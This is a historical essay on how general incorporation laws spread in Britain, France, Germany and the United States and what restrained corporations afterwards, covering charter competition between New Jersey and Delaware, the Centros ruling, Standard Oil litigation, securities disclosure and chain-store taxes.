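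Lowe's act, *The Joint Stock Companies Act, 1856* (Irish Statute Book), let seven or more people form a company for any lawful purpose by signing a memorandum and registering it, "with or without Limited Liability". Each had to take only one share, and the act set no minimum share value. The rules on accounts and auditing became part of a model constitution that companies were free to reject. Parliament kept the open registration that Gladstone's committee had proposed but made most of the disclosure optional. It extended limited liability to banks in 1858 and to insurers in 1862, when the Companies Act brought the law together in one statute.

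The number of limited companies registered each year rose from 500 in 1862 to 746 in 1863, 967 in 1864 and 992 in 1865. In May 1866 Overend and Gurney, a London finance house, stopped payments. It had become a limited company the year before, and its new directors had hidden its heavy debts from investors. More than two hundred companies collapsed within three months.

Edward Watkin, an MP and railway director, told the Commons in March 1867 that there were 2,200 companies and that 266 were in liquidation. If his total was right, at least a thousand of the 3,205 companies registered between 1862 and 1865 had already disappeared or had never started. Many of those may have cost nobody much, since a company could be registered without raising any money. H. A. Shannon, who traced the early limited companies in the 1930s, criticised public companies for their high failure rate (Foreman-Peck,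 2024, *Business forms and business performance in UK manufacturing 1871-81*).

Watkin wanted a minimum share value and unlimited liability for directors. Parliament amended the law in 1867 but left open registration and general limited liability in place. Most large manufacturers still had little interest in either. Foreman-Peck found that the partnership remained the most common legal form among the largest in 1881.

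### France

French investors could limit their liability much earlier than British ones. The Commercial Code of 1807 recognised the *société anonyme*, a share company with limited liability for all its members, but the government had to authorise each company and approve its articles. Founders who did not want to wait could form a *commandite*, a partnership in which the managers owed all the firm's debts and the other investors risked only their stake. It could issue shares, and founders could set one up without authorisation as long as the managers accepted unlimited liability.

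Many British reformers had wanted to copy the *commandite*. In 1856 the Manchester Chamber of Commerce told the Lords that much of the evidence in favour of limited liability came from experience of the French system. Parliament gave British directors limited liability anyway. In the same year, after a wave of speculation in *commandite* shares, the French government tightened its rules and required investors to subscribe all the capital before such a firm could start.

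Competition from Britain then weakened the case for authorisation. An 1862 treaty let British companies operate in France, so a company registered by seven people in London could do business in France while French founders waited for approval. In 1863 France let founders set up limited companies below a certain size without permission. The law of July 1867 extended this to share companies generally, though life insurers still needed authorisation.

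The 1867 law also imposed conditions like those Britain had just abandoned. A company needed at least seven members. Subscribers had to take up all the shares and pay in at least a quarter of their value. If a founder received shares in return for land or a patent, a shareholders' meeting had to approve the valuation. Shareholders also had to appoint auditors every year.

### The German founding boom

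Before 1870, founders in Prussia, the largest German state, needed a royal concession to incorporate. The North German Confederation abolished this requirement in June 1870, and the German Empire, founded the next year, kept the new law. Bayer and Burhop, in *If only I could sack you!*, a study of managers at large German banks, report that founders created more than 900 companies between 1870 and 1873 and sold their shares to investors. The stock market crashed in 1873, and many of the companies failed.

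The 1870 law had replaced state supervision with a supervisory board, which was meant to represent shareholders and watch the executives. In practice the founder usually appointed the first members of both boards. Some companies excluded shareholders from electing the board or restricted their votes at the annual meeting. Companies did not have to publish a profit-and-loss statement, and shareholders who discovered misconduct had few legal means of punishing it.

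The end of concessions clearly made the boom easier, but Bayer and Burhop note that French money partly financed it. After losing the war of 1870–71, France agreed to pay Germany an indemnity of five billion francs. German governments used some of it to repay their debts, which left former bondholders with cash to reinvest. The timing fits, because founders created the most companies in 1872, two years after the change in the law, when the French money was arriving.

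Austria still required a state concession for each company, yet it had its own founding boom, which ended when the Vienna stock exchange crashed in May 1873. That boom and Britain's railway mania suggest that cheap money and eager investors can produce a bubble whether or not the state approves each company. Free formation probably sped up the German boom, since officials would have taken time to examine 900 applications. The frauds are easier to blame on the rules for running companies, which let founders fill the boards that were supposed to check them.

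### The reform of 1884

Some Germans wanted to go much further than restoring concessions. Johann Tellkampf, a liberal member of parliament, called for a complete ban on share companies. The reform of 1884 kept incorporation open to anyone who met the conditions, and made the conditions much harder:

- The minimum value of most shares rose to 1,000 marks, more than most workers earned in a year, which kept small savers out of risky companies.
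- Investors had to pay for shares in full before a stock exchange could list them.
- Founders had to report in writing on how they had formed the company, and were liable for false statements.
- Shareholders elected the supervisory board, and nobody could sit on both boards.
- Every shareholder could attend and vote at the annual meeting.
- Companies had to publish a balance sheet and a profit-and-loss statement in the official government newspaper.
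- Board members faced heavier penalties for misconduct.

Bayer and Burhop looked for effects of the 1884 reform in the records of 24 large banks from 1874 to 1913. Before the reform, a bank's results had almost no bearing on whether its managers left. Afterwards, managers were less likely to leave when dividends were high relative to the share price. The banks also became less likely to reduce their share capital, which was usually a sign of trouble. In data with one observation per manager per year, such reductions appear in 8.8 per cent of observations before the reform and 0.25 per cent afterwards.

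The paper credits the reform with making bank shares safer. Some of the improvement would probably have come anyway, since the paper's earlier period begins the year after the crash, when banks were still dealing with losses from it. The paper also doesn't compare these banks with similar ones outside the reform, because it had none to use.

The stricter rules made the share company a poor fit for small businesses. In 1892 Germany created a second form, the *Gesellschaft mit beschränkter Haftung* (GmbH), which offered limited liability under looser rules but had shares that were hard to trade. By 1912 GmbHs made up about 30 per cent of new enterprises. In Britain, small firms used the same form as large ones, and the legal historian Harris notes that the Companies Act did not recognise the private company until 1907.

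## Why did the limits in the first general incorporation laws disappear?

After 1856 a British company could register with almost no conditions, but an American company that filed under a general law faced many more. State legislatures capped the capital it could raise, its lifespan and its debt, and did not let it own shares in other companies. Most of these limits had disappeared by the 1930s. The usual explanation is charter competition, the rivalry between jurisdictions for company filings and the fees they bring. It explains well why the capital ceilings and the ban on owning shares in other companies ended, but explains the end of the other limits less well.

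### What the laws limited

Legislators had opened incorporation partly to end favouritism, but the historians Lamoreaux and Novak write that people still worried that the rich could more easily use corporations to keep their advantages. The limits were a response to that worry. U.S. Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis listed many of them in a 1933 dissent, reproduced on FindLaw. He was defending a Florida tax on chain stores and wanted to show that states had once kept companies small, so he had a reason to make the list long, but he cited a statute for almost every entry.

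The capital ceilings are the easiest to follow over time.

| State | Earlier ceiling | Final ceiling | Year lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | $100,000 | $5 million | 1890 |
| Massachusetts, manufacturers | $500,000 | $1 million | 1899 |
| Pennsylvania | $500,000 | $1 million ($5 million for iron and steel) | 1905 |
| New Hampshire | $1 million | $5 million | 1919 |
| Michigan | $100,000 | $50 million | 1921 |

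Missouri kept a ceiling until 1927, and Texas still had one for certain companies when Brandeis wrote. Some states also limited how much land companies could hold. Maryland, for example, barred mining companies from holding more than 500 acres, or 1,000 in Allegany County.

Hilt tabulated the terms of the 27 general laws for manufacturers as they stood in 1860. Eleven set a maximum capital. Thirteen limited debt, usually to the amount of the company's capital or a multiple of it, and thirteen required some of the directors to live in the state. Nine ended a company's corporate status if it had not started business within two years. Hilt writes that 24 per cent of the laws limited how long a company could exist, but his regional figures imply 20 of the 27, or 74 per cent. The average limit was 39.5 years.

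Early general laws covered only certain kinds of business, usually ones that needed a lot of fixed capital, such as mining, banking or manufacturing. As with a special charter, a company had to keep to its stated purpose.

Shareholders could owe more than they had invested. New York's 1811 act made them responsible "to the extent of their respective shares", and the state's courts eventually took this to mean double liability. If the company failed, someone who had bought $500 of shares could lose that money and owe creditors up to $500 more. Ohio made shareholders liable for all of a company's debts in 1852, then restored limited liability two years later. By 1860 only California and Minnesota still had some form of unlimited liability for debts in general, though thirteen states had it for debts to employees.

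A corporation could not own shares in another unless a statute gave it that power, and general laws did not. New York banned such ownership, except for shares in a supplier of necessary materials and shares taken as security for a debt. The ban made the capital ceiling much harder to evade. Without it, the owners of a $2 million company could have set up ten more of the same size and put them all under one parent.

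Some of these limits disappeared before states were competing for filings. Connecticut's act of 1837 did not limit a company's life, Ohio dropped its ceilings on capital in 1852, and only three of the 27 laws in force in 1860 listed exact industries. Brandeis dates the spread of laws that let companies form for "any lawful purpose" to about 1875, when New Jersey was only starting to attract companies from elsewhere. Legislators in these cases seem to have decided for themselves that a rule was useless or harmful. But debt limits still existed in almost half the states in 1903, after more than a decade of open competition.

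### How a company could choose its law

Three things had to be true before a founder could choose between states as a shopper would.

To avoid a state's limits by incorporating elsewhere, a company had to be able to do business outside the state that created it. Before the Civil War, canals and railways that crossed a border usually incorporated in every state they entered, but from the mid-1850s special charters often allowed companies to do part of their business elsewhere. *Paul v. Virginia*, as lawyers read it, then opened interstate commerce to companies from any state. A state could still set terms for business done entirely within its borders, and Brandeis argued in 1933 that it could refuse companies that privilege. New York could therefore have made it hard for local businesses to operate under charters from other states, but it mostly changed its own company law instead.

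The company also had to keep its home state's rules when it operated in another state. A company with its factory, offices and shareholders in New York could be incorporated in New Jersey. New York's criminal law and property taxes would still apply to it, but if the shareholders sued the directors in a New York court, the judge would apply New Jersey's company law. Under this rule, called the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the place of incorporation governs a company's internal organisation wherever it operates. The rule is practical because a company with shareholders in ten states cannot follow ten sets of voting rules. As a result, New York's rules on capital, directors and share ownership bound only companies that chose to file there.

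A state also had to gain something by attracting companies that did no business in it. New Jersey's 1875 act taxed corporations the same way as individuals. Within a few years, Butler writes, the legislature added filing fees and an annual franchise tax, a charge for the right to exist as a corporation. The tax depended on a company's capital stock, so managers knew the amount in advance and did not have to argue with an assessor over the value of their property. The rates were low, but companies paid every year and asked for almost nothing in return. If a company sold worthless shares or cornered a market, most of the people it harmed lived in other states and could not vote in New Jersey.

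The fees mattered more to small states. Butler points out that a liberal law would bring in roughly the same sum whatever the size of the state, so it would cover a much larger share of the budget in Delaware or Maine than in New York. He admits he cannot explain why New Jersey kept its lead for so long when any other state could have copied its law.

### New Jersey

New Jersey's politicians already knew that a corporation could help fund the state. They had sold a monopoly to the Camden and Amboy Railroad, and the revenue let the state avoid direct taxes every year from 1848 to the Civil War. The 1875 act let founders from anywhere form a company and did not require its main business to be in New Jersey. The directors could meet and keep most of the books outside the state, as long as the company had an office in New Jersey with an agent in charge.

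Yablon (2007), in *The Historical Race Competition for Corporate Charters*, found that in 1881 and 1882 more firms incorporated in New Jersey than in Pennsylvania, the second-largest industrial state. This was years before New Jersey revised its corporation law in 1896, which law professors had long treated as the start of the state's dominance.

The more important change came in 1888 and 1889. Competing firms had been combining through trusts, in which the shareholders of each company handed their shares to one group of trustees, who ran all the companies together. This was legally risky, because state officials could sue a company for giving up control of its own affairs. New Jersey's legislature gave its corporations an express right to buy and hold shares in other companies. The owners of a trust could now run the same combination through a company that held the shares, called a holding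 company, under a state charter. The change was more gradual than it sounds, since New Jersey companies had already been buying shares without clear authority, and the power did not become unconditional until 1893. But no other state had given that power to companies in general. National Cordage, United States Rubber, American Cotton Oil and American Sugar Refining all incorporated in New Jersey before 1896.

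An act of 1892 stated that a company could form in New Jersey to do all of its business elsewhere. The 1896 revision combined these changes in a law that set no limits on a company's size or duration and gave founders wide freedom to write their own rules. By that year, according to the governor, the state was "practically out of debt", and it levied no statewide taxes. By 1905 it was returning some school tax money to local governments.

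In the first seven months of 1899, founders organised 1,336 New Jersey corporations with combined authorised capital of more than $2 billion. The seven largest trusts in 1904 all had New Jersey charters.

New York's legislators changed their law several times in response. In 1890 they abolished the capital ceiling and allowed companies to own shares in others in a few cases, but businesses kept incorporating elsewhere. In 1892 the legislature granted the General Electric Company a special charter modelled on New Jersey's law, although it had largely stopped granting special charters by then. Governor Roswell Flower said he approved it because the company would otherwise incorporate in New Jersey. Later that year the legislature let companies in general hold shares in others, and it revised the law again in 1901. The state's comptroller complained in 1899 that New Yorkers had put more capital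 into the wave of new companies than people in any other state, but that little of it appeared on the tax rolls. Massachusetts rewrote its law in 1903 after finding that its own businesses were incorporating elsewhere.

These episodes are the best direct evidence that competition removed the limits, because officials cited competition as their reason at the time. Other states removed their capital ceilings more slowly. Michigan raised its ceiling five hundredfold before abolishing it in 1921, some thirty years after New York did. A state could keep a ceiling as long as the companies large enough to be affected by it were willing to incorporate elsewhere.

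### Delaware

Other states copied New Jersey's law and charged less. By 1902 *The American Lawyer* carried advertisements for charters. In one, the Delaware Corporation Company offered "Perpetual Charters" and a low rate of taxation. Another, for South Dakota charters, read only, "This beats New Jersey." The Corporation Trust Company, which filed papers for clients, published a pamphlet on the advantages of Maine in 1903 and another on Delaware in 1907. One advantage listed for Maine was that its tax did not require any inquiry into the "intimate affairs of the corporation".

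Delaware was an unlikely winner of the competition for incorporations. From 1831 its constitution required a two-thirds vote of both houses for each charter and limited most companies to twenty years. General laws passed in 1875 and 1883 covered only some kinds of company and were slow to use, and lobbyists earned fees by pushing what critics called "wild-cat schemes" through the legislature. *A Home for Corporations* (Hanrahan, 2021) describes how a convention wrote a new constitution in 1897 that ended special charters and called for a general law. Thirty-four state constitutions already required companies to form under a general law. Delaware's legislature passed its law in 1899, copying nearly all of it from New Jersey's.

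New Jersey changed course in 1913, when Governor Woodrow Wilson signed seven acts that the press called the "seven sisters". They outlawed trusts and barred most new holding companies. In the standard account, companies responded by incorporating in Delaware, and New Jersey never recovered the business, even though its legislature undid most of the changes in 1917.

New Jersey's finances may explain why it risked tightening its company law. Jerneck, who studied that law at the University of Pennsylvania, told the university's magazine *Omnia* that the state had depended on its largest railway for almost all its revenue, and tightened the law once it had found other sources. *New Jersey Corporate Chartermongering, 1875–1929* (Grandy, 1989) also links the shift to Delaware to changes in New Jersey's economy. Delaware was smaller and had fewer other sources of revenue. Romano and Grandy have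 both suggested that this helped Delaware, because companies could trust a legislature that needed their fees not to change the law against them later.

Scholars now dispute whether New Jersey lost the business at all. Yablon found that its lead was shrinking well before 1913. New York was creating more corporations than New Jersey by 1901, and between 1900 and 1910 Delaware's annual total almost tripled while New Jersey's fell slightly. Andrew Verstein, in a draft of March 2025, counted all corporations, including small ones, using OpenCorporates, a commercial database with records of some 90 million American companies and other entities. In his data, New Jersey's count dipped after 1913, recovered fully after 1917 and never fell below Delaware's. New York gained most from the dip.

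Verstein concedes that the early records have large gaps. His draft compares the database with Yablon's counts from primary sources, as yearly averages for 1900 to 1910:

| State | Yablon's count | OpenCorporates |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 5,662 | 283 |
| New Jersey | 1,974 | 360 |
| Maine | 936 | 45 |
| Delaware | 793 | 46 |

The database includes about one in six New Jersey companies from that decade, but only one in eighteen Delaware companies. Verstein replies that Yablon's fuller count also puts New Jersey ahead. That is true, but Yablon's count stops in 1910, and in the database New Jersey's filings fell almost to Delaware's level after 1913. If the database's coverage was still that uneven, Delaware was actually well ahead by then. The claim that New Jersey later recovered is safer because it mainly compares the state with its own past.

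Counting every company also hides the states' competition for large ones. Delaware, which had fewer than 200,000 residents for most of the decade, created about four corporations a year for every thousand people, while New York created fewer than one. New Jersey's rate was also below one, so by then it stood out for the size of its companies and no longer for their number. Large companies later moved to Delaware, and many remain there. *Jurisdictional Competition and Corporate Law*, a study of the two states, attributes this kind of lasting success to legal infrastructure as well as to the text of the statute. Delaware's infrastructure includes a specialist court and a large body of past decisions, which another state cannot copy by passing a law.

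### Did competition lower standards?

Brandeis thought the limits disappeared because states competed with each other. The contest, he wrote, "was one not of diligence but of laxity". William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, updated this argument in 1974. He said that managers usually decide where a company incorporates, so a state that wants fees will write laws that please managers at the expense of shareholders. Cary called this a race for the bottom and wanted federal minimum standards.

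Another lawyer, Ralph Winter, gave the main reply in 1977. He argued that if a state's law let managers cheat shareholders, investors would pay less for shares in its companies. Those companies would then have more trouble raising money and be easier to take over, which would put their managers' jobs at risk, so managers had a reason to choose states whose laws investors liked. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How State Competition for Corporate Charters Has Changed the Delaware Effect* (2017) describes this as the "race to the top" view, in which competition gives states a motive to pass the best laws for shareholders.

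Yablon finds evidence for both in New Jersey. The legislature wrote its law to let trusts escape federal and state restrictions on monopoly, and it required less disclosure and gave managers more protection from lawsuits than many other states did. But the same basic law governs most large American companies today, and most scholars of company law now think it was sensible to abolish limits on size and duration. West Virginia, South Dakota and the District of Columbia went furthest, with very low fees and laws that favoured promoters, but none of them became a leading home for companies, which suggests that managers did not simply want the weakest rules.

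Researchers have also used share prices to test whether Delaware's law helps or harms shareholders. Robert Daines compared public companies between 1981 and 1996 and found that those incorporated in Delaware were worth more than similar ones elsewhere. Guhan Subramanian later found that this held only for small companies, and only until 1996, while larger ones showed no difference in any year from 1991 to 2002. Companies that choose Delaware may also differ from others in ways that a study cannot measure. At most, this evidence suggests that Delaware's law has not seriously harmed shareholders of the companies incorporated there.

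The race-to-the-top argument is almost entirely about shareholders and managers, but many of the early limits were meant to protect other people. Debt limits protected creditors. Capital ceilings and the ban on owning shares in other companies protected competitors, customers and, in the view of many legislators, democratic government. Investors have no reason to pay less for a company that is about to become a monopoly, and may well pay more. So even if the argument is right about shareholders, it gives no reason to expect that competition between states would preserve rules made for the public. The evidence from New Jersey and New York on those rules fairly clearly supports Brandeis.

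### The European test

Romano, in a survey of the American debate, notes that other federal systems have nothing like Delaware. Until 1999 the countries of the European Union competed little for company filings, partly because many of them, including Germany, applied the law of the place where a company had its head office. Under this "real seat" rule, a firm run from Hamburg had to be a German company and meet German conditions, including a minimum amount of capital that founders had to put in before they could have limited liability.

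In 1992 a Danish couple, the Brydes, registered a company called Centros in England with a share capital of £100. It never traded there. They applied to open a branch in Denmark, where they intended to do all their business. The Danish authorities refused because the couple were plainly avoiding the country's minimum capital of 200,000 kroner, which was meant to protect creditors.

In March 1999 the European Court of Justice ruled that Denmark had to register Centros's branch. Companies formed in one member state have a right to set up in the others, and the court held that choosing the country with the least restrictive rules was not in itself an abuse of that right. It also doubted that the refusal protected anyone, because Denmark would have registered the branch if Centros had done some business in England, and Danish creditors would have been no safer. The Danish authorities could still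 act against fraud. Two further rulings, in 2002 and 2003, made clear that countries with a real seat rule also had to accept such companies and could not impose their own minimum capital on them.

Marco Becht, Colin Mayer and Hannes Wagner counted more than 67,000 private companies that people from other EU countries set up in Britain between 2003 and 2006, over 41,000 of them from Germany. A GmbH, Germany's form for small firms, required €25,000 of capital, at least half of it paid in at the start, while a British company needed £1. Founders from countries with higher minimum capital and set-up costs formed more of these British companies, as one would expect if they were avoiding those rules.

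Governments then reduced or abolished the minimum capital they required of private companies. France abolished its €7,500 minimum in 2003. In 2008 Germany introduced a version of the GmbH that founders could start with one euro, provided it saved a quarter of its profits each year until it had €25,000. The Netherlands dropped its €18,000 minimum in 2012. Public companies still had to meet a minimum because an EU directive required it.

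Unlike New Jersey, Britain had not set out to attract these companies. It charged a small registration fee and no annual tax on capital, and it had made registration cheap long before to help its own businesses. So a limit can come under pressure even when no government is trying to make money by offering a way around it, if founders can register elsewhere and their home country has to accept the result.

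This pressure had limits, however. Wolf-Georg Ringe found that fewer British companies were being set up from Germany even before the 2008 reform, probably because founders had discovered the costs of running a foreign company, such as filing accounts in a second country. Denmark introduced a company with a minimum capital of one krone in 2014 and abolished it in 2019, citing fraud and unpaid taxes. At the same time, it cut the minimum for its ordinary private company to 40,000 kroner, a fifth of the minimum the Brydes had avoided.

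## What restrained corporations once anyone could form one?

Once founders could choose which state to incorporate in, a state could no longer restrain large companies through the terms of its charters. Over the next half-century, American governments tried most of the alternatives. They sued companies for exceeding their powers, passed national rules on prices and mergers, debated a national charter, made companies publish their accounts, and taxed those that opened too many shops. Courts sometimes made owners pay a company's debts. Banking was the only industry where officials went back to deciding who could start a business.

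### Ohio against Standard Oil

In 1889 David Watson, Ohio's attorney general, came across a book on trusts that contained an agreement the owners of the Standard Oil Company of Ohio had signed seven years earlier. He brought a *quo warranto* case against the company. Marcus Hanna, a Republican organiser, and others tried to persuade him to drop it, but he refused. The journalist Ida Tarbell tells the story in a chapter of her history of the company, which The Observatory republished as *The Breaking Up of the Trust*.

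The owners had transferred 34,993 of the company's 35,000 shares to nine trustees based in New York, who ran it along with other oil companies. In exchange, the owners got certificates that paid dividends from the whole group's profits. The company replied that these were private dealings between individuals over their own property, and that it was a separate legal person and had signed nothing.

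In *State v. Standard Oil Co* (March 1892), the Ohio Supreme Court rejected the defence that the shareholders, not the company, had made the trust agreement. It called a corporation's separate personality a fiction, useful for making contracts and limiting liability, which a court could ignore when someone used it to defeat its purpose. The shareholders had acted together to control the company's business, so the agreement counted as the company's own act. The agreement was also beyond the company's powers, because Ohio law required directors to run a company for its own shareholders, and the trust ran this one for the holders of trust certificates. The judges thought the trust might have made oil cheaper and better, as its defenders claimed, but said the law should go by what monopolies usually do.

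Watson had asked the court to forfeit the charter. Ohio law gave the state five years to bring such a claim, and the court refused to make an exception even though officials had learned of the agreement late. The court left the company in business and took away only its power to make and carry out the agreement. It also warned the company not to pay dividends to the trustees or let them vote.

The trust announced that it would wind up. *McDonald v. Haggerty*, an 1893 dispute over an Ohio county's attempt to tax one investor's trust shares, records that the trust began to do so and organised a successor corporation. But the trustees moved slowly, and years later many certificates were still in circulation. A later attorney general, Frank Monnett, accused the company of contempt of court in 1897. While that case was pending, the owners moved their shares into Standard Oil of New Jersey, which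 could lawfully hold shares in other companies. The contempt case ended with the Ohio judges evenly divided.

New York had no more success with the harsher remedy, so the Ohio court's mild one was not the main reason for the failure. In 1890 New York's highest court upheld the forfeiture of a sugar refiner's charter because the refiner had joined the sugar trust. Within a year, the trust's owners reorganised as a New Jersey corporation. In *Distilling & Cattle Feeding Co. v. People ex rel. Moloney* (1895), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a judgment of ouster against the whisky trust's corporate successor, but its distilleries soon had new corporate owners. A state could cancel only charters it had granted. The owners kept the refineries, the customers and the money, and could buy another charter elsewhere.

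### National rules on prices and mergers

Conduct rules apply to a company whichever state chartered it, so a company could not escape a federal rule by reincorporating in New Jersey. Congress passed the first important federal conduct rules for railways in the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which required "reasonable and just" rates, banned secret discounts and set up a commission to hear complaints. The Supreme Court ruled in 1897 that the commission had no power to set rates, and railways won most of the early cases that reached the court. Congress did not give the commission power to set maximum rates until it passed the Hepburn Act in 1906.

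The Sherman Act of 1890 applied to business in general and outlawed contracts and combinations "in restraint of trade", as well as attempts to monopolise. The government brought only eighteen cases in the first eleven years and lost the most important one. In 1895 the Supreme Court let the American Sugar Refining Company, the New Jersey successor to the sugar trust, keep the Philadelphia refineries that had given it nearly all the country's refining capacity. The court held that the act applied to commerce but not to manufacturing, which included refining sugar.

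The country then went through its largest merger wave yet. In *The Great Merger Movement in American Business* (1985), Naomi Lamoreaux counts more than 1,800 manufacturing firms that disappeared into consolidations between 1895 and 1904. Of the 93 new companies whose market shares she could trace, 72 controlled at least 40 per cent of their industry, and 42 controlled at least 70 per cent. About half of all the consolidations took New Jersey charters, according to *Progressive Era Conceptions of the Corporation* (Hutchison, 2017).

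The Sherman Act may even have encouraged mergers. The Supreme Court ruled against price-fixing agreements in 1897 and 1899, while the sugar decision seemed to protect companies that simply bought their rivals. Hutchison notes that open cartels declined in the act's first decade as consolidation grew. Lamoreaux gives more weight to the price wars of the 1890s depression, in which manufacturers with expensive new plants could not afford to stop producing. The two explanations are compatible, since firms wanted to stop competing and merging was the safest legal way to do it.

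The government regained ground in 1904, when the Supreme Court voted five to four to break up the Northern Securities Company, a New Jersey holding company that controlled two competing railways. Its owners had argued that New Jersey had authorised it to hold the railways' shares. The majority held that a state charter could not authorise a breach of federal law.

The federal government sued Standard Oil in 1906. In 1911 the Supreme Court found that the company had monopolised the oil trade and ordered it to distribute its shares in 33 subsidiaries to its own shareholders. The court also read the Sherman Act as banning only unreasonable restraints of trade, which gave later defendants more room to argue that their conduct was reasonable.

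The order ended the single management that Ohio had failed to end nineteen years earlier, but it left the same people owning each of the resulting companies in the same proportions. John D. Rockefeller, the founder, became richer because the share price rose sharply within a year. Standard's share of oil refining had already fallen from about 90 per cent around 1880 to under two-thirds, largely because rivals had opened new oilfields in Texas and elsewhere. The former subsidiaries took years to start competing with one another.

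### The national charter that nobody could agree on

James Madison proposed in 1787 that Congress should be able to create corporations, but the Constitutional Convention rejected the proposal because it feared national monopolies. The merger wave revived the idea. Hutchison uses "chartering" to cover federal incorporation, federal licences and federal standards for state companies, and finds that it had the support of two presidents, both main parties, big business, organised labour and the farm lobby between 1899 and 1914. Even with that support, Congress passed none of the chartering bills.

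Supporters of a federal law wanted opposite things from it. At a conference on trusts in Chicago in 1899, the Democratic politician William Jennings Bryan proposed requiring a federal licence for any corporation that traded across state lines, to override the lax laws of New Jersey and Delaware. A licensed corporation would have to publish details of its business, hold no monopoly and issue no "watered" stock, meaning shares worth more on paper than the company's assets. The same year, Rockefeller recommended a federal law to the U.S. Industrial Commission, which Congress had set up to study the economy, because he wanted protection from strict states like Ohio. John Gates of the American Steel and Wire Company offered "substantial" fees for such protection. James Dill, the lawyer behind New Jersey's 1896 law, wanted an optional national law much like it.

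President Theodore Roosevelt thought that large corporations were necessary and that the federal government should supervise them. In 1904 his Bureau of Corporations, a new agency that investigated companies, proposed a compulsory licence for interstate business. To keep it, a company would have to file reports and meet federal standards for its capital and management. The bureau's head, James Garfield, preferred a licence to federal incorporation because he doubted that Congress had power over firms that only manufactured, a question the sugar decision had left unsettled.

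The most serious attempt was another bill that Hepburn sponsored, in 1908. Union leaders, bureau officials and lawyers for the banker J. P. Morgan helped write it. A company that registered and disclosed its finances could ask the bureau to clear a merger in advance, while a company that stayed out would still risk prosecution. Unions that made certain disclosures would be entirely exempt from the Sherman Act. Morgan's lawyers tried to exempt "reasonable" combinations, even by unregistered companies. Roosevelt refused and strengthened the government's supervisory role.

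The coalition fell apart within weeks. Small manufacturers hated the exemption for unions, and both they and anti-monopoly groups thought the bill favoured the trusts. Morgan's lawyers no longer liked the bill they had helped to write. In January 1909 the Senate Judiciary Committee rejected it, comparing the president's proposed power to excuse companies from the Sherman Act with the power James II of England had claimed to set aside laws.

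President William Howard Taft tried again in 1910 with a federal incorporation law for interstate companies with capital of at least $100,000. Progressive Republicans and Democrats demanded that the government be able to revoke the charters. Business supporters would not accept this, because they wanted legal certainty from a charter. The states had faced the same dispute after the *Dartmouth College* case, and settled it by reserving the power to amend charters when they granted them. Congress could not agree to do the same. In 1911 Senator John Sharp Williams of Mississippi proposed the reverse of the Roosevelt plan, with fixed limits on interstate companies that no official could waive. His proposal also failed.

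Hutchison concludes that state company law survived by default, because its opponents could not agree on a replacement. His account of 1908 and 1910 supports this. He found no organised resistance from New Jersey, which had the most to lose, and a New Jersey congressman sponsored Taft's bill. But constitutional doubts also led reformers to favour licences over federal incorporation, so disagreement may not have been the only cause. The bills were aimed at big companies in interstate trade, so if Roosevelt's or Taft's had passed, founders could still have formed a small local company as easily as before.

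In 1914 Congress added more rules on corporate conduct. The Clayton Act banned buying a competitor's shares where this would substantially reduce competition, and a new Federal Trade Commission replaced the Bureau of Corporations. Companies soon found that they could buy a competitor's factories instead of its shares, and Congress did not close that gap until 1950. The idea of a national charter was still under discussion in 1934, when Means collected the arguments for one in a memorandum, *Federal Incorporation*.

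### Making companies publish their accounts

Almost everyone in these debates supported "publicity", including Rockefeller's colleagues and some opponents of federal chartering, but they disagreed about whom it was for. Bryan thought that people who could see a monopoly's profits would not put up with its prices. Henry Rogers of Standard Oil wanted investors to have accurate information and then look after themselves.

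The Bureau of Corporations, set up in 1903, served neither purpose well at first. It could investigate any interstate corporation except a railway, but it reported to the president, who decided what to publish. Between 1904 and 1906 Garfield made informal agreements with several large companies, many of them under Morgan's control. They opened their books, and he promised to warn them of any violations so they could correct them before the government sued. Companies that refused risked prosecution. Standard Oil was among the companies the bureau exposed. The bureau's 1906 report on Standard's secret railway rates helped prepare the federal suit that broke up the company.

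States regulated the sale of shares more strictly. From 1911 Kansas required promoters to get an official's permission before selling securities in the state, and the official could refuse if he thought the investment unsound. Many states copied the law. Sellers avoided these laws by selling by post from other states, much as companies had avoided strict charter laws by incorporating elsewhere.

After the 1929 crash, Congress chose to make companies disclose information to investors rather than seek permission. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a statement describing its business, finances and managers. If the statement is false, the people responsible can owe investors damages. Officials can block a sale because the statement is misleading, but not because they think the shares are a bad investment. The Securities Exchange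 Act of 1934 set up the Securities and Exchange Commission and required companies listed on a stock exchange to keep reporting. Neither act controls who may form a company. They apply when a company raises money from the public, which most small firms never do.

Economists have argued for sixty years about how much the acts achieved. In 1964 George Stigler compared new share issues from the 1920s with issues from around 1950 and found that investors had done little better, relative to the market, after the law. Their returns varied less, which could mean that the law had deterred fraud, or only that it had deterred risky companies. A better test came from a 1964 amendment that extended the reporting rules to large companies whose shares did not trade on an exchange. Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen found in 2006 that shares of the most affected companies gained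 between 11.5 and 22.1 per cent relative to comparable listed shares while the amendment was pending, so investors evidently valued the information. The study does not show whether the law benefited workers, customers or competitors, the people Bryan had wanted publicity to protect.

### Taxing the number of shops

States could still tax business inside their own borders, and in the 1920s and 1930s many used this power against chain stores. According to *The Anti-Chain Store Movement, Localist Ideology*, a law review article, opponents argued that the chains were ruining independent shopkeepers and small towns, and that concentrated economic power threatened democratic citizenship. Florida's 1931 law set an annual licence fee for each shop, which rose with the number of shops under one owner.

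| Shops under one owner | Fee per shop if all are in one county | Fee per shop if they are in several counties |
|---|---|---|
| First shop | $5 | $5 |
| 2nd to 15th | $10 | $15 |
| 16th to 30th | $15 | $20 |
| 31st to 50th | $20 | $30 |
| 51st to 75th | $30 | $40 |
| Above 75 | $40 | $50 |

Thirteen corporations challenged Florida's chain-store tax law, and in *Liggett v. Lee* (1933) the U.S. Supreme Court upheld most of it. The Court reasoned that running many shops under one owner was a different way of doing business from running one, so a legislature could tax it differently. But the majority struck down the extra charge for having shops in more than one county, because it could find no reason why a chain that opened a shop a few feet over a county line should pay more on all its existing ones. Florida argued that the law was really aimed at giant corporations. The majority replied that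 the law applied to any owner, including individuals, and that the Court would not guess at a hidden purpose.

Justice Louis Brandeis would have upheld the whole law. Historians have long relied on his dissent for its list of abandoned limits on companies, but its legal argument is less familiar. Doing local business as a corporation, he wrote, was a privilege that a state could grant or withhold. Florida could offer it only to small companies, or only to those with shops in one county, and could withdraw it if experience showed that it did harm. In his view, the state could therefore also charge any fee for the privilege, reasonable or not, and a company that thought the fee too high could leave.

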